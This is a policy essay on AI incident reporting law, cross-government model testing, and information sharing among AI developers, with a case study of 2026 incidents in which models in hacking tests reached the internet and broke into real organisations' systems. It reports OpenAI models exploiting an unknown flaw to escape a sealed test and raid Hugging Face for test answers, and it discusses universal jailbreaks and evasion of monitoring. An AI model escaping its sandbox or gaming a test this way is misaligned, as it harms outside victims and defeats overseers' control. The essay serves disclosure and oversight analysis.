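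Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models.

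The AI Office also receives a safety report on each model before the model goes on the market, so it may learn of a dangerous capability before any incident. Again, the report goes from one company to one authority. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential but allows the Commission to exchange it with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

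None of the four regimes requires officials to tell rival developers about an incident. When New York's office decides whether to pass on a report, it may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities" besides government agencies, but it is allowed to send the report only to governmental entities. Companies have to rely on their own agreements to warn one another.

### One incident, two deadlines

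Suppose that on Tuesday 1 December 2026 an AI agent, working without human supervision, breaks into the control systems of a European power company, destroys equipment worth $1.2 billion and causes a blackout. The blackout is on the news, but backup supplies work and nobody is in danger afterwards. On the same day, the developer discovers from its logs that its model caused the blackout, and nobody else knows this.

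The incident is reportable in California because an unsupervised cyberattack caused more than $1 billion in damage, and in the EU because it disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer has signed the EU code and sends each report on the last day allowed.

| Date | What happens | Who knows the model caused the blackout | What they know about each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The developer checks its logs | Developer | Nothing yet |
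| 3 December | The developer reports to the AI Office, where an official reads the report | Developer, AI Office | The AI Office knows that the developer knows |
| 7 December | The AI Office emails the developer a question about the report, and the developer reads it | Developer, AI Office | Each knows that the other knows |
| 16 December | The developer reports to California, but nobody opens the report | Developer, AI Office | No change |
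| 18 December | A California official reads the report | Developer, AI Office, California | California also knows that the developer knows |
| 31 December | The developer sends the AI Office its first four-week update | Developer, AI Office, California | No change, unless the update mentions California |

The cause of the blackout becomes mutual knowledge among the three on 18 December, 17 days after the developer discovered it. They still don't have level two, because the developer doesn't know that anyone in California has read the report. The developer and the AI Office reached level two through the email on 7 December, but no law required the AI Office to send it.

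The officials could work out more from the published deadlines. On 18 December, a California official who knows the EU's rules could infer that the AI Office should have had a report for two weeks. On 16 December, an official in Brussels could infer that California should have received a report, though not that anyone there had read it. Both would be assuming that the developer had followed the rules and had classified the incident as they would. California's largest fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation, which may be too small for a regulator to be certain that a large company has complied.

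The developer could remove most of this guesswork by stating in each report who else will receive one and when. SB 53 doesn't require that. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The gap between the reports to the two governments could also be longer. The EU's two-day deadline covers cases where a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer that suspected its model on 1 December would have to report to the AI Office by 3 December, even if it did not confirm the cause until 10 December. If "discovering" an incident under California law means confirming it, the developer could wait until 25 December to report to California.

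If the same thing happened in January 2027, New York and both Illinois authorities would also be due a report after three days. California would be the last of the five recipients, even though several of the largest developers are headquartered there.

The AI Office can question the developer as soon as it has read the report, regardless of what California knows. To give the developer consistent orders, the two governments must each know that the other is involved. Rival developers, whose agents might attack another power company in the same way, receive nothing. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary might include the blackout, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so a rival could read it without realising that its own model had the same weakness. Illinois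 might not publish even that much about a January 2027 incident until January 2029.

### Early reports and reliable reports

California's legislators justified incident reporting by arguing that officials need prompt information to monitor, assess and respond to emerging dangers. In the blackout example, the AI Office could help warn other power companies on 3 December, 15 days before anyone in California read about the cause. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour deadline as an important improvement on California's 15 days.

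According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to record relevant information continuously because signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to report before their lawyers have settled every question, though act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

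The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file many of these reports, warns that deadlines can produce "premature and unreliable reports" if companies are expected to have found the root cause or measured the full impact by then. It also warns that overly broad definitions could make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. A wrong report could do further damage if officials passed it on and another agency acted on it.

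The state laws don't demand a full analysis within days, which the objection about root causes gives good reason to avoid. In each of the three states, the first report needs only a few basic facts, and the developer may file an amended report later but doesn't have to. An early notice followed by a fuller report can give officials time to act and the company time to investigate. The EU code comes closest to this because it makes the later reports compulsory. New York's office could require them too, since it has the power to make rules requiring more information after an incident.

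Corrections also have to reach everyone who saw the original report. Suppose California forwards a developer's first report to a federal agency, and the developer later tells California that the model was not to blame. SB 53 does not require California to forward the correction, so the federal agency might go on investigating the wrong model. Officials could prevent this by recording who receives each report and sending them every amendment.

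Developers can also make early reports more reliable by writing down what they observed and leaving conclusions for later. For example, a developer that suspects its model caused a blackout could report that "on 1 December our logs showed the agent connecting to the power company's network", which will remain true even if an intruder turns out to have caused the damage.

Faster reports are useful only if someone acts on them. The Forum points out that requiring companies to report incidents does not give the recipients the capacity to respond. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing its law. The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident but sets no deadline for officials to read the report, so nobody outside the office can say when the state will know of the incident. Requiring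 officials to read and acknowledge reports by a deadline would help, and the acknowledgment would also show the developer that the government knew.

### Which government tests a new model first

Most incident reports come after harm has occurred, but testing can reveal a danger before a model is released. In September 2026 the American and British governments clashed over who should get to test first.

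*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a shorter justification: "Because they're American companies."

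The request had an effect within days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Anthropic had limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and cited a Politico report that the companies had not objected to the request.

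The White House then reversed its position. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal doesn't oblige companies to share their models, and Anthropic had already withheld one before reports of the request appeared, so British access still depends on each company's decision.

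Letting one government test a model first can be reasonable. If a new model can find weaknesses in government computer systems, its developer may want to limit access until officials have fixed them. Britain would lose little if the American review had a fixed length, such as two weeks, and left enough time for British tests before release. If the review had no end date, British officials couldn't tell whether American testers had found a danger, found nothing or not yet started. They might also get the model too late to test it properly.

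Giving both governments access on the same day would remove that delay, but neither would know what the other had found. American testers might discover that a model can break into power grids, while British testers discover that it can hide its actions from the developer's monitoring software. These findings are much more alarming together than either is alone, but until someone compares them, the two governments have only distributed knowledge of the combined danger. If both governments report only to the developer, it may be the only party able to make that comparison.

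## What developers tell one another, and what the law lets them say

The four reporting regimes leave it to companies to warn one another. Six of the largest developers have a voluntary agreement for doing so. The agreement restricts how they may use a warning, and antitrust law restricts what they may agree to do in response.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to share safety information with one another. Neither SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, nor any startup belongs to the Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

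Members share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards, or poisoned training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, attack computer systems or act without human control

The companies may use what they learn for only nine purposes. They may use it to improve their threat detection, safeguards, monitoring, safety tests and plans for responding to incidents. They may also use it to do safety research, develop models more safely, write internal safety policies and find flaws in their own systems. A company that receives a dangerous prompt could train a filter on it but could not use it to make its chatbot more popular.

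In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results promising. It said the agreement had led to concrete improvements at member companies and practical resources against misuse, but it did not say how many findings members had shared or how quickly those findings reached the other members. That makes it hard to judge whether members share most of what they find or only what does them little harm to share. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. The Forum plans to admit other developers and to explore sharing with governments.

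### A clearinghouse between finders and defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes an early-warning system that would let many more people report a dangerous capability, including developers, the evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, would sort the reports by seriousness and assign each to an agency. The coordinator could also alert AI companies, cloud providers or the firms that make DNA to order.

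Six companies that warn each other directly need 15 working relationships, and 20 companies would need 190. With a clearinghouse, each company needs only one, and the coordinator can combine reports from people who have never heard of one another. But everyone then depends on the coordinator's speed and judgement, which is one reason the proposal would also keep direct links between companies.

The proposal gives the example of a model found, partway through training, to be very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, and officials then use the model to find and repair weak points. Rival developers appear only when the government later imposes security requirements on all domestic developers.

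Leaving rivals out is reasonable when only one model has the capability, since each extra recipient could leak the finding. If a prompt works on several companies' models, leaving those companies out would be a mistake, because they are the ones that can block it. A coordinator would therefore need different lists of recipients for different kinds of finding.

The United States still has no such clearinghouse for AI. The proposal built on a reporting duty in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a smaller step. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of ordinary software flaws since 1988.

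### One notice with names, or several without

The wording of a warning determines what its recipients learn about one another, whichever network carries it. Suppose a clearinghouse discovers that a prompt works on models from four developers. It could send all four a notice that lists every recipient, or write to each separately without mentioning the others.

If everyone is sure to read a dated notice within a day, the notice with names makes the finding common knowledge among the four developers by the end of that day. The separate letters produce only mutual knowledge, no matter how much time passes. The clearinghouse knows that all four have been warned, but each developer knows only that it has been warned itself.

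The difference also matters when letters can get lost. Suppose each copy independently has a 99% chance of arriving. Suppose also that a developer that receives a letter without names thinks there is a 50% chance that the clearinghouse wrote to any particular rival, independently of whether it wrote to the others.

| | Notice naming all four | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, to a recipient, that one particular rival has been warned | 99% | 49.5% |
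| Chance, to a recipient, that all three rivals have been warned | 97% | 12% |
| State of the group if delivery within a day is certain | Common knowledge | Mutual knowledge |

A developer might be willing to suspend a feature only if it were two-thirds confident that a particular rival would do the same. That developer might act on the notice with names, but it would ignore the separate letter unless it expected the rival to suspend the feature anyway. The same four companies have the same prompt in both cases, so the separate letters work just as well if each company only has to repair its own models.

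If only companies with the flaw receive the notice, naming the recipients would show each of them which rivals are vulnerable, and a leaked copy would show attackers where to try the prompt. The clearinghouse could hide which companies are vulnerable by sending every notice to every member. It would not need to print the names, because everyone would know the membership list. The Forum, with six members, could easily adopt such a rule. A larger scheme would run a greater risk of leaks. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, the chance of a leak is 4% with four recipients and 18% with 20.

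A blind copy is the worst choice for a regulator that wants to work with the developers. If the clearinghouse blind-copies the regulator on a warning, the regulator knows that all four developers have been warned, but the developers don't know that the regulator has been warned too. They may withhold information the regulator already has.

### When a recipient may not tell its regulator

Suppose a Forum member shares a dangerous prompt with the other five, and one of them finds that the prompt also works on its own model. The agreement lists nine permitted uses, and telling a regulator is not among them. The closest is improving a company's own compliance procedures. Unless the agreement has a separate exception for regulators, the second company can repair its model but is not allowed to pass the warning on to a regulator.

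Reporting laws fill only part of this gap. A private agreement would not excuse a company from reporting an incident, but a prompt that nobody has misused generally doesn't count as an incident. Confidentiality therefore matters most for findings that the law doesn't require companies to report to a regulator.

As a result, nobody may put the evidence together. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past AI safeguards. Officials might know that such a group was looking for a way past a certain filter, while six companies knew that such a way existed. Only someone who knew both facts would see how urgently the filter needed fixing.

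Confidentiality still does harm even if the company that found the prompt tells the regulator. The regulator and all six companies then know about the prompt, but when an official asks another member whether it has repaired its model, that member may feel unable to admit knowing about the problem. The official cannot distinguish a company that fixed the flaw last week from one that never received the notice. If the original notice named the regulator as a recipient, members would have no reason to conceal from the regulator that they had received it.

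The Frontier Model Forum warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would respond by sharing less. A scheme could do this in New York and Illinois, where a rival's warning could give a developer grounds for belief, which will start the 72-hour reporting deadline.

But the warning is about duties, and a company can be allowed to tell a regulator without being required to. Legislators could specify that a shared notice alone never starts a reporting deadline, and the Forum could let recipients pass notices on to regulators when they choose. The Forum already accepts that developers may voluntarily brief governments on new capabilities and early test results. Some companies might still share less if they thought a rival would give their findings to an official. They would have less to fear if the official could not base a fine on a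 shared notice.

### Researchers who promise to keep quiet

Outside researchers can be the only people who know that several companies' models have the same flaw. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. These jailbreaks defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a danger to all of them.

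Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both programmes required a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbade participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's terms covered all prompts, findings and communications.

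Suppose a researcher discovers that one prompt gets past the safeguards on models from three developers, and submits it to one developer's programme. The programme's agreement may forbid her to warn the other two. The developer could warn them through the Forum, but only if it suspected that they shared the flaw, and it may not want rivals to know that its safeguards failed. A warning through the Forum would also not reach SpaceXAI, if it were one of the other two.

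Two developers could receive the same prompt from different researchers under separate agreements. Each would fix its model without learning that the other had the same problem, and neither would have a particular reason to warn a third developer.

Companies have a good reason to ask for some secrecy, since a researcher who publishes a working prompt before they can block it makes it available to attackers. But telling another developer in private creates much less of that danger, if any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions that would let researchers notify governments and any other developer whose models have the flaw. Anthropic has shown that this can work with its programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies.

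Researchers may also not learn whether anyone has read their report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is partly to blame, because acknowledging a report creates evidence that the company knew of the danger.

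The proposed remedy is a clearinghouse that would notify every developer affected by a flaw and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix it before publication. It would also grade jailbreaks on a common scale. At present each developer grades reports itself, so one may treat a flaw as an emergency while another gives it low priority.

### Sharing a finding and agreeing on a response

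American antitrust law lets a company decide on its own to sell less, but it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to do so. A developer that tells a rival about a dangerous prompt is not asking it to restrict anything. Each company can decide for itself how to repair its model, and customers of both get a safer product. But if the two agree to withhold their models for a month, customers have fewer products to choose from, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

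According to Just Security, some sharing of information about AI security risks is presumably already legal. But an agreement to limit model releases could resemble a restraint on output. Courts condemn some such restraints "per se", meaning without weighing their benefits. Even when courts do weigh the effects, they look mainly at competition, and public safety arguments tend to do poorly.

In the earlier example of a joint suspension, a developer could be 99% sure that its rival had read a report but only 63% sure that the rival would stop, because the rival might not take the report seriously or might prefer to carry on. Sharing the report deals with doubt about whether the rival has read it, and a common severity scale could reduce doubt about whether the rival takes it seriously. Only a promise to stop deals directly with the possibility that the rival would prefer to carry on. Antitrust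 law is most permissive about information that adds little to a developer's confidence, and it treats promises between competitors most harshly, even though a promise to stop would add the most.

Companies also avoid conversations that may well be legal. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". They may have had other reasons for holding back, including rivalry. But researchers who must wait for a lawyer before calling a competitor will often not call, and a dangerous prompt can spread while they wait.

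Official advice became scarcer in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*, but by August they had issued no guidance on AI security. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

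### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect both sharing and agreed delays, but would treat them differently. It would cover AI models that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape human control, as well as theft by hostile states.

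| | Sharing a finding | Agreeing to delay or limit a model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | Written notice before the companies act |
| Contents of the notice | – | The specific risk and the scope of the restriction |
| What companies must prove if someone sues | Good faith, and security as the exclusive purpose | The same |
| Conduct the bill expressly leaves illegal | Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, exchanging price or cost information | Anything beyond reducing the risks the bill lists |

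The bill doesn't require companies to wait for approval, so they could suspend their models the same day they send their notice. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the suspension seemed likely to make the risks worse overall. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls on how they use it, and the Forum's list of permitted uses would be a start.

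The notice would not inform a safety regulator, because the Justice Department would have to keep it confidential and could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order. An antitrust official could know why three developers had suspended their models but be unable to tell the officials who test those models. The companies would have to warn those officials separately, and should say in the warning that they had notified the Justice Department.

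The protection would also leave some uncertainty. Companies would have to prove that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. This could be difficult for a developer that had fallen behind, because a pause would give it time to catch up. And an American exemption would not bind European competition authorities.

An article in Just Security compares the bill to the law that settled a similar question about cybersecurity. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies announced that sharing information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust problems. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress wrote the protection into law in 2015. The article supports the bill, and its authors' organisation advised the sponsors on it. The 2015 law is a good precedent for sharing information, but it did not protect anything like an agreement to keep products off the market.

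The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Supporters had also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. But the companies had no exemption to rely on in September, when four of them faced a lawsuit over their public statements.

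### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Dario Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded publicly in agreement. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement on pacing automated research that employees of several AI companies signed.

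A public exchange like this helps companies coordinate because each leader can see what the others have said and knows the others can see it too. The plaintiffs treat it as evidence of a deal. A court might distinguish between leaders agreeing that the industry should slow down and companies agreeing to withhold particular models until a particular date. Until a court does, cautious lawyers may advise executives to say less about what they would do if their rivals stopped.

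The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Nor, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do they object to companies asking the government for regulation. A developer could therefore announce that it will suspend any model that fails a certain test, whatever its rivals do. Rivals would then have a reason to expect it to stop, and the developer would have asked them for nothing in return. Saying "We will stop if you do" is legally riskier, because a rival that said yes could appear to be accepting an offer. If companies need more assurance than one-sided promises can give, a government order to stop would provide it without an agreement between them.

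Official guidance would be a smaller step than an exemption. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations have urged the antitrust agencies to issue guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. That would probably be enough to get engineers at different companies talking about dangerous prompts. It would be less help to companies that want to agree on a pause, because it doesn't bind state authorities or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

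### A planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that they tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

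Their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the new authority would have no government oversight. The companies originally wanted some, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies have not yet decided how the authority would enforce its rules.

Before anyone has a finding to share, a standards body could fix several of the problems with notices by requiring every notice to carry a date and a list of recipients, and every member to read it within a day. These rules should also raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement to pause, because they would concern how companies communicate, not how much they sell.

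Who would have to follow them is still uncertain. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Early warning is especially valuable to those developers because they cannot repair or withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

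## The 2026 testing breaches: one cause, four developers, separate announcements

In late July 2026 four developers learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests run by the same supplier, Irregular. Anthropic told the public on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta followed in the first week of August, and Google confirmed its own case on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic. One can reconstruct most of who knew what, and when, from the companies' statements.

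### Three separate failures

News reports often grouped the Irregular incidents with two other cases that had different causes.

In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. The models had been taking an internal hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

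Each of Irregular's tests required a model to break into a made-up company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they didn't have to escape the test environment to get online. In one scenario the made-up company shared its name with a real website, and several developers' models attacked that website.

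AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a test in which agents had access to the open internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's.

| | Hugging Face breach | Irregular incidents | AI Security Institute incident |
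|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | OpenAI | Irregular | The institute |
| How the models reached the internet | They exploited an unknown flaw | Through a connection left open by mistake | The testers gave them access |
| Whose models | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| First public account | Mid-July | 30 July | Early August |

### How Anthropic came to look

OpenAI published its statement of 21 July before it had finished investigating, while it was still working with the software's vendor on a fix. A week later, it named the software and added that its models had got into four accounts on other services. It published its full findings on 26 August.

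According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's preliminary disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking tests, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents.

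The three incidents came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Irregular later said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone reading transcripts at random would probably never have found one, but Anthropic knew from OpenAI's case what to look for.

Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, where Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed anything.

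Accounts differ on when the first breach happened. Constantin dates the incidents to May, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) gives the same month for Google's three. But Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April, so the first known breach happened then, about three months before anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed it.

Whether Anthropic "knew" during those months depends on the definition. It knew in Halpern and Moses's sense as soon as it had the transcripts, but in the everyday sense only when its staff read them. The law firm Lowenstein points out that records can prove afterwards what happened, but don't prevent damage unless someone has a reason to read them in time.

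### Who told whom in late July

Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations on Monday 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) quotes a company statement that Meta also heard from Irregular. Google learned of its case at the end of July, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

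Anthropic told Irregular about the open connection, and Irregular then told the other three developers. Constantin's report that Irregular told all four is therefore wrong about Anthropic. Anthropic says neither company knew of the connection until Anthropic's own review found it. Irregular's account is consistent with this, since it describes containing the problem after working on it with one of its customers.

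| Date | What happened | Developers that knew about their own case | Developers the public knew about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic identified its three incidents | Anthropic | None |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular | Anthropic | None |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI | At least Anthropic and OpenAI | None |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account | At least Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic |
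| 31 July | Irregular had told Meta and Google by about this date | All four | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI published its account | All four | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| By 6 August | Meta confirmed its case | All four | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| 7 August | Irregular declined to say whether there were others | All four | The same three, perhaps more |
| Mid-August | Irregular published its findings | All four | The same three, apparently the full list |
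| 18 September | Google confirmed its case | All four | All four |

It is much less clear what regulators knew. According to Lowenstein, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI identified its models as responsible. But The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. California's reporting law probably did not require them to, since nobody was hurt. Officials may have had only the public announcements to rely on. If so, they did not know about the Irregular incidents until 30 July or about Google's part in them until 18 September.

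A government body can also be dealing with a similar incident of its own. The AI Security Institute detected its incident the day after Anthropic contacted Irregular. Both groups of investigators were trying to work out how a hacking test had reached the internet, but nothing in the public statements suggests that either knew about the other that day.

### What the developers could know about one another

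Anthropic named Irregular in its announcement, so any developer that had received a notice from Irregular could see at once that it and Anthropic had the same problem. Anthropic could not tell from public sources which other developers had it until they made their own announcements.

OpenAI knew a little more by 4 August. It wrote that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment, but it did not name those developers. It may have known that others had the same problem without knowing exactly which ones.

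By 6 August, three of the affected developers had gone public and Google had not. Google therefore knew of four affected developers, while the others knew of only three unless Irregular had told them about Google. Google was in a similar position to the regulator that receives a blind copy of a warning.

OpenAI promised on 4 August to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on safer ways of testing. At such a meeting, Google's staff could have listened to three rivals discuss Irregular's fault while the rivals assumed Google was there only out of general interest.

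None of this delayed the repair. Irregular controlled the testing environment and says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement. To fix the fault, it only needed to know that the fault existed. The breaches are not an example of the generals' problem, because no two developers had to act together and none would have lost customers by acting first. Uneven knowledge did, however, damage outsiders' understanding of what had happened.

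### What Irregular would and would not say

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether the three publicly known companies were the only ones with the problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that Irregular could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson did say that the three known cases had exactly the same cause.

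Irregular had already told Google by then, so answering "no" would have been false. Answering "yes" would have led reporters to look for a client that had not chosen to speak. Refusing to answer was the natural way to protect Google, but this works well only if a company also refuses when it has nothing to hide. A supplier with no other affected clients would usually be glad to say so, and attentive readers could have taken the refusal as a hint that Irregular had others.

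Irregular published its findings in mid-August and wrote that it had timed them to follow public comments "from all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers involved. Irregular may have assumed that Google would never comment, since Google felt that its incidents did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

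Irregular also argued that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", because they all came from one test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate. Anthropic's account supports him. Its three incidents had the open internet connection in common, but they came from different scenarios, and the duplicated company name mattered in only one of them.

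Nobody has published the total number of organisations affected, and adding up the announcements wouldn't give it. Anthropic and Google each reported three, while OpenAI and Meta each described at least one break-in. Irregular says different models attacked the same website, so some victims may appear in more than one company's count. Unless someone has combined the four developers' records, the total is still distributed knowledge.

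### What would have happened if OpenAI had waited

OpenAI coordinated its July announcement with Hugging Face but not with other developers. Anthropic began its search two days after the announcement and had its answer after three. Irregular heard after six days and told OpenAI after eight.

If OpenAI had said nothing about its role until its full findings were ready on 26 August, 36 days later, and Anthropic had then reacted as quickly as it did, Anthropic would have contacted Irregular on 1 September. Unless someone else had noticed the open connection first, Irregular would have kept running tests with it through August, giving models more chances to break into real systems.

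A joint announcement would have been even harder to arrange. On 21 July the other developers did not yet know about their own incidents, so they could not have agreed on a date. Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had not waited to announce.

Still, OpenAI's public announcement directly prompted only one of the known searches that found a breach at Irregular. The announcement set off the discovery, but Meta and OpenAI both say they learned of their own cases from Irregular, which notified developers privately. OpenAI was already examining its test records that week, and had more reason than anyone to do so, yet it still needed Irregular to tell it about this breach.

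A private warning from OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum might have prompted the same search, but it would not have gone directly to independent evaluators or to developers outside the Forum. Keeping quiet would also have been worse for Hugging Face's users, who already knew that an AI agent had broken in and had good reason to want to know whose it was.

Early publication carried little risk in this case because OpenAI described what its models had done without giving attackers a method they could easily copy, and at first it withheld the name of the flawed software. The episode is good evidence for disclosing a failure early when others can check for it without learning anything dangerous, but much weaker evidence for publishing the details of a flaw that attackers could exploit.

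### One fault counted several times

The separate announcements made the Irregular incidents look like a spreading loss of control. Chan (2026) covered the first of them under the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, although Anthropic had said that Claude did not deliberately try to escape.

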